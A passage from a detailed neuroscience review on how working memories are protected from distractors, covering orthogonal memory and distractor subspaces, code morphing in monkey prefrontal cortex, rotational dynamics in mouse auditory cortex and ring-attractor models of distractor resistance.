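Demixed principal component analysis does not require the axes for different variables to be orthogonal, so a right angle between them can be a finding. Bayones and colleagues consider it more convincing when the axes come from separate periods, conditions or parts of the data, or hold up across them. Fitting the axes on some trials and measuring their overlap on others also prevents the method from separating two codes by fitting noise.

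### Planes that have too little room

Two planes in a three-dimensional space always share at least a line, as a floor and a wall do. So if a figure shows memory and distractor planes at 90 degrees in a space of three principal components, their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The distractor can then move population activity along the shared line exactly as a change in the remembered item would. If activity varies equally in all directions within each plane, half of each code's variance lies in the other plane.

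Two planes can be fully orthogonal only in a space of at least four dimensions. More generally, subspaces of k and l dimensions in an n-dimensional space share at least k + l − n dimensions whenever that number is positive. Projecting neural activity into three dimensions can therefore create overlap. Two planes that are orthogonal in the full population may share a line once the analyst keeps only three dimensions. Angles from a three-dimensional plot are useful as an illustration, but a test of orthogonality should use enough dimensions for the subspaces to be fully orthogonal.

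### What averages leave out

Many of these calculations use activity averaged over trials, often from neurons recorded in different sessions. Neurons recorded together tend to fluctuate together, and if their shared noise lies along the readout, adding more neurons does little to reduce it. Combining sessions removes these shared fluctuations. The angle between the average codes may still be right, but it no longer shows how well a readout could separate the codes on a single trial. Simultaneous recordings can show this, and they also let researchers check whether the distractor pushes activity further along the memory axis on trials where the animal makes a mistake.

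A convincing case for orthogonal codes should include:

- all the principal angles, including the smallest, and the shared variance in both directions
- a comparison with unrelated codes that occupy the same dimensions as the data
- the reliability of each code and the angle after correcting for noise, with its uncertainty
- results from trials that the analyst did not use to fit the axes, and a method that allows angles other than 90 degrees
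- evidence that the distractor is decodable from the same population
- simultaneous recordings, if the claim is about protection on individual trials

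## Memory and distractor codes in monkey prefrontal cortex

Few prefrontal neurons fire at a steady rate through a memory delay. Many gradually increase or decrease their firing while the monkey remembers the same thing. This was a problem for the orthogonal-subspace account even without distractors, because a protected direction is of little use to a downstream circuit if the memory doesn't stay in it.

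### A fixed memory in changing activity

Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012), in *Neuronal Circuits Underlying Persistent Representations Despite Time Varying Activity*, showed that such changes need not affect a memory if they stay in a null space. In their model, neuron i has activity aᵢ and a feature vector dᵢ, which is what one unit of its activity adds to the remembered stimulus s:

s = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

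If the feature vectors are linearly independent, a change in one neuron always changes s, because changes in other neurons cannot cancel it. But cortex probably has many more neurons than it needs for the stimuli it represents, so their contributions overlap and changes can cancel.

The model's connections make them cancel automatically. Each neuron's activity decays with a time constant τ while the other neurons excite or inhibit it:

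τ daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + Σⱼ Lᵢⱼaⱼ

Here Lᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. For s to stay constant whatever the pattern of activity, the weights must satisfy

dᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼLⱼᵢ

This means that each neuron passes on to the others exactly as much of the stimulus as it loses through its own decay.

The smallest example has two neurons, A and B, that excite each other with a weight of 1. Each adds 1 to the stored value per unit of activity. Suppose a cue raises A's activity to 20 and leaves B silent.

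| Time after the cue | A | B | Stored value, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half a time constant | 13.7 | 6.3 | 20 |
| Two time constants | 10.2 | 9.8 | 20 |

An experimenter would see one cell fade and the other ramp up, although the memory hasn't changed. Druckmann and Chklovskii simulated a slightly larger network, in which the activity oscillated for more than 30 time constants while the stored stimulus stayed the same.

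A distractor in the null space, such as one that adds 5 to A and subtracts 5 from B, leaves the sum unchanged. It also has no delayed effect, because the readout weights in this model are also the network's selection vector. But a distractor that only adds 5 to A permanently raises the stored value to 25, because the network accumulates any input along its readout. The theory identifies the directions in which a distractor would be harmless but does not explain why a distractor would lie in one of them.

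The balance also has to be precise. If the outgoing weights replace only 99 percent of what each neuron loses, s decays with a time constant of 100τ, or two seconds if τ is 20 milliseconds. The delays in many monkey experiments are about that long.

Murray and colleagues (2017) looked for a stable memory in hundreds of neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering either a location or the frequency of a vibration. According to Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019) in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, Murray's group applied principal component analysis to the delay-averaged activity. In the low-dimensional subspace this produced, the activity for each stimulus kept its position from the cue through the delay, although the activity of single neurons changed considerably. Three earlier circuit models could not reproduce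 this combination, but a linear network could.

A stable subspace is a stronger result than a stable geometry, which only requires the distances between the population's responses to different items to stay the same. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found a stable geometry in four monkeys on three versions of a remembered-location task, even while the code was changing. If the whole pattern of responses rotates, the distances stay the same, but a readout with fixed weights decodes the wrong location, so a downstream circuit would have to adjust its weights to follow the rotation.

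Activity outside the stable directions may also have a function. Stroud and colleagues proposed that loading a memory efficiently produces a changing code, and recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex confirmed one of their theory's main predictions.

### The code changes after a distractor

Murray and colleagues studied delays without distractors, and a group in Singapore added a distractor to the delay. Two monkeys saw a red square for 300 milliseconds at one of eight places around the centre of a screen and waited a second. A green square then flashed somewhere else, and after another second the monkeys had to look to where the red square had been.

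A decoder trained on lateral prefrontal activity in the first delay could not read the target's location in the second, and one trained on the second delay failed on the first. The code was stable within each delay, and the group's 2017 study called the change between them code morphing. The frontal eye fields kept their code across the two delays but lost much of the information after the distractor. Neurons with mixed selectivity were necessary and sufficient for the morphing and were more common in lateral prefrontal cortex than in the frontal eye fields. The area with the more flexible code thus preserved the memory better, but a comparison of two areas can't show whether flexibility and better memory are causally linked.

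In the 2019 study, Parthasarathy and colleagues looked for a part of the code that did not morph. They recorded 256 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex and analysed 244 of them, using seven target locations. After reducing the activity to 58 dimensions, they searched for an eight-dimensional subspace, U, that minimised

‖U(D₁ − D₂)‖ − (β/2)(‖UD₁ᵃᵛ‖ + ‖UD₂ᵃᵛ‖)

where D₁ and D₂ are the activity in the two delays for matching targets, and the superscript marks activity with its mean subtracted. The first term penalises any movement between delays. Without the second term, the best solution would be a subspace in which nothing happens at all, so that term rewards differences between targets. With β set to 0.1, stability counted for much more than information.

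In the subspace they found, a decoder identified the target on 68 percent of first-delay trials and 70 percent of second-delay trials, almost as well as it did with all 58 dimensions. It did about equally well when trained on one delay and tested on the other. The code also remained stable while the distractor was presented, a period they had not used to find the subspace. A subspace fitted to four of the targets also worked for the other three.

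Seven targets produce at most seven shifts between the delays, so a 58-dimensional space always contains directions perpendicular to all of them, along which activity is stable. Finding such directions that also separate the targets is harder. When the researchers shuffled the target labels in the second delay, the same search produced a subspace that held little information and still morphed. In the real data, the shifts for different targets were more nearly parallel, which makes a stable readout possible. If every target's activity shifts by the same vector m, any readout perpendicular to m does not change.

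A common shift alone can make cross-decoding fail, but it can't have been the only change, because the neurons that drove the morphing had different location preferences before and after the distractor.

The result depends on how the subspace is found. The method of Murray and colleagues gave a subspace that was stable before the distractor, but the code in it changed afterwards. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the targets, gave a subspace from which the target could be read in both delays, although the points representing the targets shifted within it. A coarse choice among seven locations would survive that shift, but a more exact memory might not. The optimised subspace also had more than 95 percent of its variance along a single dimension, whereas the full activity needed six dimensions to account for that much. A noisy downstream circuit might be unable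 to use the weaker dimensions.

The population also held the target outside the stable subspace. Tang and colleagues report that decoding in the space perpendicular to it reached 36 percent in the first delay and 32 percent in the second, compared with about 14 percent by chance. On error trials, information fell in both spaces, and the two drops did not differ significantly. Parthasarathy and colleagues accept that they lack sufficient evidence to tie the stable subspace in particular to behaviour. They also had no evidence that a downstream area reads it.

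### A motor plan in the second subspace

Parthasarathy and colleagues' model suggests that a non-memory input arriving with the distractor, rather than the distractor's location, may change the code. They simulated a ring of 80 units in which each location excited ten neighbouring units. A distractor as strong as the target, or weaker, did not reproduce all the features of the recordings. The model did reproduce them when a separate non-memory input excited ten random units while the distractor was on. This input created additional bumps of activity without erasing the first, and the code morphed. It could be a general alerting signal, an expected reward or a plan to move.

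Tang and colleagues pursued the last possibility with 226 neurons from the same area. They treated the average activity in each delay, D₁ and D₂, as a mixture of a memory signal M and a preparation signal P:

D₁ = M + aP

D₂ = bM + P

Each pair of values for a and b gives one solution for M and P. The researchers chose the pair that minimized the mutual information between the two signals, a = 0.12 and b = 0.65. One signal was therefore strong in the first delay and fell to 65 percent of that strength in the second, while the other was almost absent until the distractor had passed.

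The method assumes that the two signals are as independent as possible, so the low dependence between them is not a finding. The angles between the two subspaces are more informative because the method does not constrain them. All the principal angles were smaller than those between random subspaces, so the codes overlapped more than unrelated codes would in the full space. There was also small but significant interference between the signals. When both were present, the separation between target locations, relative to the scatter between trials, was 7.1 percent lower in each subspace than with one signal alone.

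The memory and distractor codes came from overlapping sets of neurons. Neurons that contributed strongly to one subspace tended to contribute strongly to the other, and only 14 contributed almost exclusively to a single subspace.

Another effect weakened the memory more. Decoding accuracy in the memory subspace fell from 60.5 percent in the first delay to 39.9 percent in the second, as accuracy in the other subspace rose to 42.6 percent. The population's average firing rate stayed the same. Tang and colleagues could reproduce this pattern in two kinds of model only by adding divisive normalisation, which scales every neuron's activity to keep the population's average constant. Orthogonality keeps each signal out of the other's readout, but a new signal still weakens the old one because the two share a limit on firing.

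In comments eLife published with the paper by Tang and colleagues, the reviewers doubted that the two signals were memory and motor preparation. The monkey always looked to the place it had remembered, so the task could not separate the two. One reviewer cited an experiment in which monkeys had to look away from a remembered spot, and neurons in this area represented the spot rather than the eye movement. The researchers replied that their method did not favour a signal that begins after the distractor, and that they had interpreted the signal as motor preparation afterwards. The distractor was the last cue to when the monkey would have to move.

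The recordings also gave some direct support for this interpretation. Of 73 neurons with location preferences both in the second delay and just before the eye movement, 47 percent had matching preferences in the preparation signal and the pre-movement activity, more than expected by chance. The memory signal showed no such match with the pre-movement activity.

The reviewers had suggested using error trials to separate the two functions, but the monkeys made too few errors for that. The published paper reports that decoding fell on error trials in both subspaces, without a general increase in noise. This comparison can't show that the subspaces have a special role, because together they contain all the linearly decodable information in the average activity of the two delays. The researchers also softened one sentence, which now calls the results the first evidence "suggesting", rather than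 "showing", that one area holds two cognitive processes in separate subspaces.

Parthasarathy and colleagues had already proposed an experiment with two distractors after the target, which would test the interpretation. The code should morph after the first distractor if the cause is a general signal that every distractor triggers, and after the second if the cause is a motor plan, because the second better predicts when to move.

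One reviewer asked whether the second subspace might hold a memory of the distractor. Tang and colleagues could decode the distractor's location from the whole population, but accuracy in the second subspace was only 17.9 percent, compared with about 14 percent for guessing among seven locations or 12.5 percent among eight. When the monkeys made errors, they looked to the distractor's location no more often than chance predicts.

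The second subspace thus carries a plan for the correct response, so its small overlap with the first does little to explain how the memory survives the distractor. Both signals refer to the same location on every trial, so a leak from one to the other would usually support the right answer. The low distractor accuracy in the motor subspace is closer to evidence of shielding, but seven dimensions out of 226 would miss much of the distractor signal even without shielding. The more relevant comparison is between the distractor's code and the memory subspace.

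### Several items in one memory

A sequence task is closer to the distractor problem in one respect, because new stimuli arrive while the population already holds earlier ones. Xie and colleagues (2022) recorded thousands of prefrontal neurons in monkeys that memorised sequences of locations, using calcium imaging, which detects neural activity through fluorescence. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in which three targets were drawn from six locations in a hexagon, and the monkeys later had to look at them in order. During the delay, the population activity was a sum of three parts, one for each position in the sequence. Each part had its own two-dimensional subspace, in which the six locations were also arranged in a hexagon, and the three subspaces were nearly orthogonal. The same subspaces also worked for new sequences.

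With such a code, a readout for the second position can recover the second location whatever the other two are. If all three positions shared one subspace, the sequence A, B, C would give the same sum as C, B, A, and the order would be lost however strong the memory signal was.

Two explanations for the near-right angles don't involve interference. Many neurons contributed to the code for only one of the three positions, which by itself makes the codes more orthogonal, although the groups of neurons did overlap. Donnarumma and colleagues propose that separate subspaces exist because planning requires having all the steps available at once, so that a later step can still change an earlier one. Their simulation also produces nearly orthogonal subspaces, but this nearly follows from its design, which gives each location at each position its own population of neurons.

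Remembered items can move between subspaces. Tian, Chen and colleagues, in *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, recorded frontal cortex while monkeys recalled a sequence either forwards or backwards, depending on a cue. When the monkeys reversed the order, items moved from one position's subspace to another's, and two additional subspaces appeared temporarily. A computer program that swaps two values often uses a temporary location in the same way, to avoid overwriting one of them. Whatever protects items in these subspaces must therefore also allow controlled transfer between them, and a fixed right angle between the subspaces doesn't explain that transfer.

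These monkeys had to store each new stimulus because every item in the sequence was relevant, whereas a distractor should leave no lasting trace in the response. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* reviews a study of reward-guided choice with the same limitation. Orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex held two offers in orthogonal subspaces, but the animals needed both offers to decide. The 2020 review described the evidence for orthogonal storage of relevant and temporarily irrelevant items as "still relatively scarce", and researchers have since compared cued and uncued memory items more directly.

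### The same memory under different tasks

Park, Holmes and Snyder (2025), in *Compositional architecture*, separated the remembered location from the planned movement, as the reviewers of the Singapore work had wanted. In a "look" task, two monkeys had to look at the remembered location of a dot. In a "no-look" task, the dot reappeared alongside a new one and the monkeys had to look at the new one, so they could not know during the delay where they would have to look.

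Of 2,168 visually responsive prefrontal neurons, 319 had a location preference early in the delay in at least one task. Only 27 percent of these passed the significance test in both tasks, but this does not by itself show that the tasks use mostly separate memory cells, because a cell with a weak preference can easily miss the threshold in one task by chance. Park and colleagues calculated that fewer than half would pass in both even if every cell were truly tuned in both.

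They therefore compared the memory's coding axes in the two tasks. Early in the delay the axes were 23 degrees apart, compared with about 20 degrees between two estimates from the same task. Late in the delay they were 63 degrees apart, but noise alone produced an angle of 56 degrees. Neither difference was significant. The code for which task the monkey was doing lay in a subspace orthogonal to the memory, so a readout could recover the location without information about the task.

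The late delay leaves some doubt. In the look task, a decoder trained on that task identified the location, in one of six sectors, on 89.8 percent of trials, but one trained on the no-look task was correct on only 64.5 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain part of this gap. A movement plan that exists only in the look task would also produce a gap. The memory signal was indeed stronger in the look task, but the difference between tasks was larger in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than in the frontal eye fields, the reverse of what one would expect from an eye-movement plan.

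The orthogonal task code could also partly reflect colour or a slow drift in the recordings, because the tasks came in long blocks and used different colours, green for look and red for no-look. Even if it does represent the task, the monkey needs that information, so it is not a distractor. The study best supports reuse of one memory code, which agrees with an experiment described in *Cognitive Control*, a 2024 review. In that experiment, three tasks with common parts shared subspaces for those parts, most clearly in lateral prefrontal cortex.

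### Targets and distractors in the same recordings

Recordings that track both a target and a true distractor are less common. One of the clearest cases is Jacob and Nieder's number task, in which prefrontal cortex ended up representing both numbers equally well. In *Cell-type-specific modulation of targets and distractors by dopamine D1 receptors*, Jacob, Stalter and Nieder (2016) used a similar task to study what controls the recovery of the target's signal after the distractor. Blocking D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, strengthened target coding after the distractor in cells that were probably pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Stimulating the receptors weakened it. Both effects were reversed in cells that were probably inhibitory.

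Recovery therefore depends partly on the chemical state of the circuit. A fixed angle between the target and distractor codes would not explain this by itself, but dopamine could strengthen or weaken the target signal without changing its direction.

*The prefrontal cortex as an isomorphism machine*, Wang's (2025) doctoral thesis from Jacob's laboratory, found that monkeys developed different strategies for protecting memories from distractors. The recordings suggested that separate parts of prefrontal cortex receive sensory input, store memories and retrieve them. If the distractor and the memory mainly involve different cells, anatomy alone could make their codes nearly orthogonal. The differences between monkeys are a further complication, because an average over two animals can describe a strategy that neither uses.

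The Singapore recordings also contain both a remembered target and a decodable distractor, but the published comparisons cover the target in two delays and the distractor in the motor subspace. More recent work tracks how target and distractor codes rotate relative to each other during adolescence.

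## Rotation of sensory codes into memory codes, and rival mechanisms

In the Singapore recordings, the code for a remembered location changed after a distractor had appeared. A code that changed sooner, during the delay, could protect the memory before the next stimulus arrived. Early protection matters most in sensory areas, where new stimuli arrive through the same connections as earlier ones and tend to push activity in the same directions. A memory stored along those directions is vulnerable to interference from whatever the animal sees or hears next.

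### Chord sequences in mouse auditory cortex

Libby and Buschman, in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, recorded 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice. The mice heard 1,500 four-chord sequences a day for four days. Each chord lasted 100 milliseconds, followed by 75 milliseconds of silence. The first two chords predicted the third: A and B usually led to C, and X and Y usually led to C′. On 20 percent of trials, the third chord was the unexpected one. Another 12 percent of trials used a mixture of C and C′, and the researchers left these out of the main analysis.

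The coding axis for each pair of chords came from the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two apart from the population's activity. On day 1, the axis that separated A from X was at 94 degrees to the axis that separated C from C′. By day 4 the angle had fallen to 77 degrees, so the codes for chords that usually occurred together had moved closer. Hearing A now also moved the activity towards C, about a quarter of a second before C was due.

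Because of the overlap, the third chord also shifted activity along the axis that separated A from X. C pushed the activity towards A, and C′ pushed it towards X. This does no harm in the usual sequences, but after A, B and an unexpected C′, the activity moved towards X although the mouse had heard A. On day 4, activity along the A/X axis averaged 0.32 standard deviations in the correct direction during the first chord and 0.16 in the wrong direction during an unexpected third chord, so a readout along this axis would have misidentified the first chord.

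A new classifier, trained on activity during the third chord, could still decode from the population whether the sequence had begun with A or X, and the third chord did not overwrite this signal. The new memory axis was at 94 degrees to the C/C′ axis and nearly orthogonal to the original A/X axis. Libby and Buschman concluded that the code for the opening chord had rotated away from the directions that new sounds affect.

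The training of the classifiers explains part of this protection. The memory classifier learned from equal numbers of all four sequences, so it had to ignore the third chord to succeed. The sensory classifier learned from activity before the third chord, so it couldn't learn to ignore that chord. The experiment shows that a readout can recover the opening without interference and that this readout differs from the sensory one, but it doesn't show that any part of the brain uses it.

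We would also expect a right angle between the memory axis and the C/C′ axis if the two codes were unrelated. The angle was about 104 degrees on day 1, and the change to 94 was not significant. The clearer effect of learning was that the two sensory codes moved closer to each other but not to the memory code.

### Stable and switching neurons

Libby and Buschman first considered whether separate groups of cells carried the sensory and memory codes. They used an algorithm to sort neurons by how their preference for AB or XY changed over the sequence, and found two broad types. Stable neurons kept their preference throughout, while switching neurons reversed it. Both types contributed to both axes, which argues against separate groups.

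Four neurons are enough to show how this mixture rotates a code. Suppose each neuron responds to A and X with a difference of one unit, and we count the difference as positive if it favours the neuron's initial preference. The sensory code is then (1, 1, 1, 1). If the last two neurons switch, the memory code is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the two neuron by neuron and adding up gives

1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0

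so the codes are at 90 degrees. A new sound that pushes all four neurons up by 3 changes a readout along the sensory code by 12 but leaves a readout along the memory code unchanged, because the pushes on the stable neurons cancel those on the switching ones.

If only one neuron switches, the memory code is (1, 1, 1, −1). The products of matching entries in the two codes now sum to 2. Each code has a length of 2, so the cosine is 2/4 = 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. The same sound now changes the memory readout by 6, half as much as it changes the sensory readout. In general, if a fraction f of equally responsive neurons switches, the cosine is 1 − 2f, so the codes are at a right angle only when half of the neurons switch.

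In the mice, stable neurons outnumbered switching ones, making up 40 percent of all recorded neurons against 13 percent, while the rest had no significant preference. If every selective neuron counted equally, this ratio would rotate the code by only about 59 degrees. Individual neurons also changed how much they contributed. Among stable neurons, the weights on the two axes were related with a slope of only 0.5, which widens the angle further. Some of this variation may be real, but some could be estimation error, which also pushes angles towards 90 degrees. The recordings averaged about 19 neurons per mouse per day, so the weight estimates can't have been very precise.

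A neuron might also switch for reasons unrelated to storing a memory. Neurons that have just responded strongly often respond less for a while, so a cell that fired for A could fire less during the third chord after A than after X, and its preference would appear to reverse. The later signal could also be a trace of the second chord, because B always followed A and Y always followed X. The researchers had also chosen the chords so that pitch moved in opposite directions from A to B and from X to Y. Depending on the exact pitches, a cell tuned to low sounds might then prefer A to X and afterwards Y to B. Libby and Buschman found more stable and switching neurons than they would expect if a cell's preferences for successive chords were unrelated, but pitch tuning could relate those preferences without any transformation of a memory.

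### Efficiency and purpose

According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Libby and Buschman also used computational models to compare ways of producing orthogonal codes, and found that combining stable and switching neurons required fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

In the four-neuron example, rotation saves neurons because a separate set of memory cells would double the number to eight. The four neurons could instead keep or reverse their preferences at random, but the two codes would be at right angles only if exactly two neurons reversed, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations. Rotation has less advantage over random changes in a larger population, where random changes bring the two codes close to 90 degrees. The saving in neurons is therefore a stronger argument for rotation in small circuits than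 in an area with as many neurons as auditory cortex.

Noise gives another reason to rotate a memory. *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics* describes networks optimised to remember a stimulus despite continuous random noise, with no distractors. The best networks had rotating activity. In a four-unit version, two units switched to the opposite preference, as in the example above. The rotating networks preserved the stimulus better than a simple attractor, which keeps accumulating noise along its memory axis. The published review objects that the paper considers only linear networks, whereas attractors usually resist noise because neurons respond nonlinearly. Even so, a rotating code can arise in a network that has never had to resist a distractor.

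This makes it harder to infer a purpose from the mouse recordings. The neuroscientist Anastasia Kiyonaga, who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that "the information changes because it needs to be protected". But the mice had no task that required them to report the first chord, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have remembered it less well with a smaller rotation. The closest thing to evidence of a function is a correlation across trials. On day 4, when the memory signal was stronger just before the third chord, the population responded more strongly to that chord if it was unexpected. This would fit the idea that the memory helps compare new sounds with expectations, though a general factor such as alertness could strengthen both signals.

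### Selecting one of two memories

The code in the mice changed without any instruction. Panichello and Buschman, in *Shared mechanisms underlie the control of working memory and attention*, studied a change that depended on what a monkey had to do next. Two monkeys saw two coloured squares, one above the other, and had to remember both colours. After half a second or a second, a cue indicated which colour to report. After another delay, the monkey looked at the matching colour on a colour wheel. The computer rotated the wheel randomly on each trial so the monkey could not plan the eye movement in advance.

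The monkeys were off by an average of 51.8 degrees on the wheel, compared with 38.1 when they had only one square to remember. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. The researchers recorded neurons in four brain areas, including 682 in lateral prefrontal cortex. About a third of the neurons there that represented the colour of one square also represented the colour of the other.

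Before the cue, the prefrontal population represented the colour of each square in a separate plane, with the colours arranged in their order on the wheel. The median angle between the two planes was 79.1 degrees. After the cue, the selected colour moved into a new subspace that was nearly the same whether the monkey had selected the upper or the lower square. The planes for the two cases were only 20.1 degrees apart.

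The angle of 79.1 degrees overstates the separation before the cue, because Panichello and Buschman measured it in a space of three principal components, where two planes always share a line. They made a more informative comparison in the full population by projecting the four groups of colours into each subspace. The groups formed a quadrilateral with an area of 86.1 units in their own subspace and 35.2 in the other square's subspace, so about 40 percent of the area remained. Noise adds some area even when subspaces don't overlap, but the result is closer to partial than to complete separation.

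The change matches what the monkey needs to know. Before the cue, it has to remember which colour was where, and separate planes keep the two colours distinct. After the cue, the position no longer matters, and a circuit that guides the search of the colour wheel can use the same weights for either square. When the cue came before the squares, so that the monkey already knew which one mattered, the planes were only about 35 degrees apart soon after the squares disappeared. On trials with inaccurate reports, the planes were less well aligned after the cue, the opposite of what we would expect if more orthogonality were always better.

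The colour the monkey did not have to report is the closest thing to a distractor. Its signal in lateral prefrontal cortex didn't weaken after the cue, so suppression there can't explain how the monkey kept it out of the report. The signal stayed nearly orthogonal to that of the selected colour, at 80 to 86 degrees before the cue and 76 to 82 afterwards (the middle half of the estimates). Panichello and Buschman propose that a circuit reading the new subspace would be unaffected by the unselected colour, but they did not identify such a circuit. The unselected colour also differs from a true distractor because it was as relevant as the other colour until the cue, so the monkey had stored it deliberately.

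### Four ways to protect a ring attractor

Zahorodnii and colleagues examined how rotation compares with other defences. They built ring attractors by hand, giving each network one way of holding a direction of motion while a distractor appeared:

- In a gating network, the memory cells inhibit the relay cells that bring in the stimulus.
- In a strong attractor, the recurrent connections are much stronger than the input connections.
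- In a network with reshuffled tuning, each memory cell has one preferred direction in its input connections and a different, randomly chosen one in its recurrent connections.
- In a network with inverted tuning, the two preferred directions are the same in 55 percent of the cells and opposite in the other 45 percent.

All four networks solved the task about as well as networks trained on it, so a network's success at remembering through a distractor doesn't show which defence it uses.

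Reshuffled and inverted tuning both rotate the code. While the cue is present, its input largely determines which cells fire. Once the cue has gone, the recurrent connections determine this instead, so a cell whose preferred direction differs between the input and the recurrent connections changes its preference. A later distractor arrives through the same input map as the cue. It therefore excites cells scattered around the memory ring in the reshuffled network, or two groups on opposite sides in the inverted network, and most of its effect cancels. The cue can still enter because the ring holds no memory yet, so even the small majority of matching cells in the inverted network is enough to determine where the bump of activity forms.

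The researchers compared these defences using the strength of the network's connections. Between two cells, strength depends on the difference between their preferred directions, and a cosine curve fits this relation well. The height of the curve measures how strongly one group of cells can push a bump in another. They measured three such heights:

- a₀, for the recurrent connections at the end of the delay
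- a₁, for the input connections, with the memory cells ordered by their preferences during the cue
- a₂, for the same input connections, with the memory cells ordered by their preferences at the end of the delay

The structural amplitude ratio, a₁/a₀, is the strength of the input relative to the memory's own connections. A strong attractor makes this ratio small. The functional amplitude ratio, a₂/a₁, is the share of the input's coordinated drive that remains after the cells change their preferences. Reshuffled and inverted tuning make this second ratio small without changing any connection. For the inverted network, it is roughly 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1. On an idealised ring, the functional ratio is also the cosine of the angle between the sensory and memory codes, so 0.1 means an angle of about 84 degrees.

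Multiplying the two ratios gives a₂/a₀, which measures how strongly a late input can move the memory. Zahorodnii and colleagues built thousands of networks with different combinations of stronger recurrent connections and reshuffled tuning. Networks did well when the product was below 0.25, whatever combination produced it, and the product predicted the size of their errors with a correlation of 0.92 on logarithmic scales. Networks did not need a small product on the same memory task without a distractor.

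They then measured the ratios in 20 networks trained with distractors. The structural ratio averaged 0.463 and the functional ratio 0.062, giving a product of about 0.03. Stronger recurrent connections alone would have left the product well above 0.25, so most of the reduction came from units changing their preferences. These changes covered a wide range of angles, as in the network with reshuffled tuning, and the units did not form separate stable and inverting groups.

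### Inverted preferences in area MST

The medial superior temporal area (MST) of macaques is useful for comparing these mechanisms. According to Zahorodnii and colleagues, it is the first area along its visual pathway in which neurons both respond to motion and keep firing selectively while the monkey remembers that motion. They analysed recordings from two earlier experiments with three monkeys in total. In each experiment, just over 60 neurons had a preferred direction both while the cue was visible and during the delay.

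The changes in preference between those periods clustered at 0 and 180 degrees. A gate or a strong attractor alone would produce only the cluster at 0, reshuffled tuning would produce a wide spread, and inverted tuning would produce both clusters. The trained networks thus performed the task with a different arrangement from that of the monkeys' neurons.

The researchers also compared all the responses in each model with those in MST using Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one set of responses to match the other as closely as possible. A combination of gating and inverted tuning came closest to the data in both experiments, with a distance of 0.13 in one and 0.20 in the other. In the first, the distance between two halves of the recorded neurons was 0.11, which is about as small as a distance could be with those data.

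This match is stronger evidence for inversion than for a gate. In the models with a gate, half of the units were relay cells, which keep their preferences, so adding the gate also increased the proportion of stable cells. The MST data contain more stable cells than inverting ones, by roughly two to one judging from the numbers of cell pairs in a related analysis. A model with more stable cells might therefore fit better whether or not MST has a gate.

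That ratio would also weaken the protection that inversion provides. If two thirds of equally responsive cells are stable and one third inverting, a third of a distractor's push remains, compared with a tenth in the hand-built network. The memory would then be fairly exposed to distractors unless the recurrent connections were also stronger than the input or a gate blocked part of the distractor.

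Another analysis tested whether the cells belong to a ring attractor. If the remembered direction lies between the preferred directions of two cells, a small random shift of the bump should increase the firing of one and decrease that of the other. If the remembered direction lies to one side of both, their firing should rise and fall together. Pairs of MST neurons recorded at the same time followed this pattern. Cells with similar preferences also shared more of their fluctuations, including when one cell was stable and the other inverting, which suggests that both types belong to the same circuit.

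These measurements don't show how a distractor affects the memory in MST, because the researchers analysed only the cue and the delay immediately after it, before any distractor. They left out the first 200 milliseconds of the delay to avoid brief aftereffects of the cue, but a longer period of reduced firing in cells the cue had strongly driven could still look like inverted tuning.

### Which distractors cause errors

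Monkeys' errors in Suzuki and Gottlieb's location task provide evidence about the gate. The monkeys made more errors when the distractor was near the cue, whereas inverted tuning alone predicts more errors when it is far away. Under inverted tuning, a cue at 90 degrees starts one bump at 90 through the stable cells and a competing bump at 270 through the inverting cells. The bump at 90 normally wins by a small margin, but a distractor near 270 strengthens its competitor and can reverse the outcome.

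Adding a gate to the model reverses its prediction. The relay cells that carried the cue were recently active, and inhibition from the memory cells may not yet have shut them off. A distractor close to the cue uses many of the same relay cells, so it gets through more easily than a distant one. A gate without inverted tuning makes the same prediction, so the errors support gating but are not evidence for inversion.

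The evidence for the combined mechanism therefore comes from two kinds of experiment. Neurons in MST showed the inverted preferences while monkeys remembered directions of motion, but it was other monkeys, remembering locations, that made the errors. Zahorodnii and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ and call the parallel suggestive. They propose adding systematic distractors to the motion tasks to compare errors and neural activity in the same animals.

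### Observations that separate the mechanisms

Such an experiment would have to measure more than the angle between the sensory and memory codes. That angle distinguishes the two rotating mechanisms from the other two, but it doesn't show whether tuning is reshuffled or inverted, or whether a gate operates alongside either process.

| Mechanism | Sensory and memory codes | Change in each cell's preferred direction | Distractor input to the memory cells |
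|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Aligned | None | Mostly blocked once the gate has closed |
| Strong attractor | Aligned | None | Present, but weak compared with the recurrent input |
| Reshuffled tuning | Nearly orthogonal | Spread over many angles | Present, but scattered around the ring |
| Inverted tuning | Nearly orthogonal | Either none or 180 degrees | Present, but split between opposite sides |

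The response of the memory cells to the distractor is the most direct test of gating. If they respond to it as strongly as to the cue, a gate can't be blocking much of it. In the mice, the third chord was easy to decode from the same population that carried the memory, which rules out a complete gate before auditory cortex. Results from Jacob and Nieder's number task rule one out for prefrontal cortex during that task, although neither finding excludes a partial gate.

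Varying the interval between cue and distractor would also help distinguish the mechanisms. If near distractors cause errors because the gate is still closing, those errors should become less common as the interval grows. Inverted tuning has no gate, and its weakness to far distractors should last as long as the two bumps compete. A strong attractor should fail mainly when the distractor is intense.

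An experimenter would also need to know that the recorded cells store the memory the monkey uses. Zahorodnii and colleagues note that delay activity in MST might have another function, and that the memory might be stored and protected further along the pathway, for example in lateral prefrontal cortex. In that case, MST neurons would still invert their preferences, but the inversion would not be why the monkey remembers the cue.

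## Human brain imaging of memory under visual distraction
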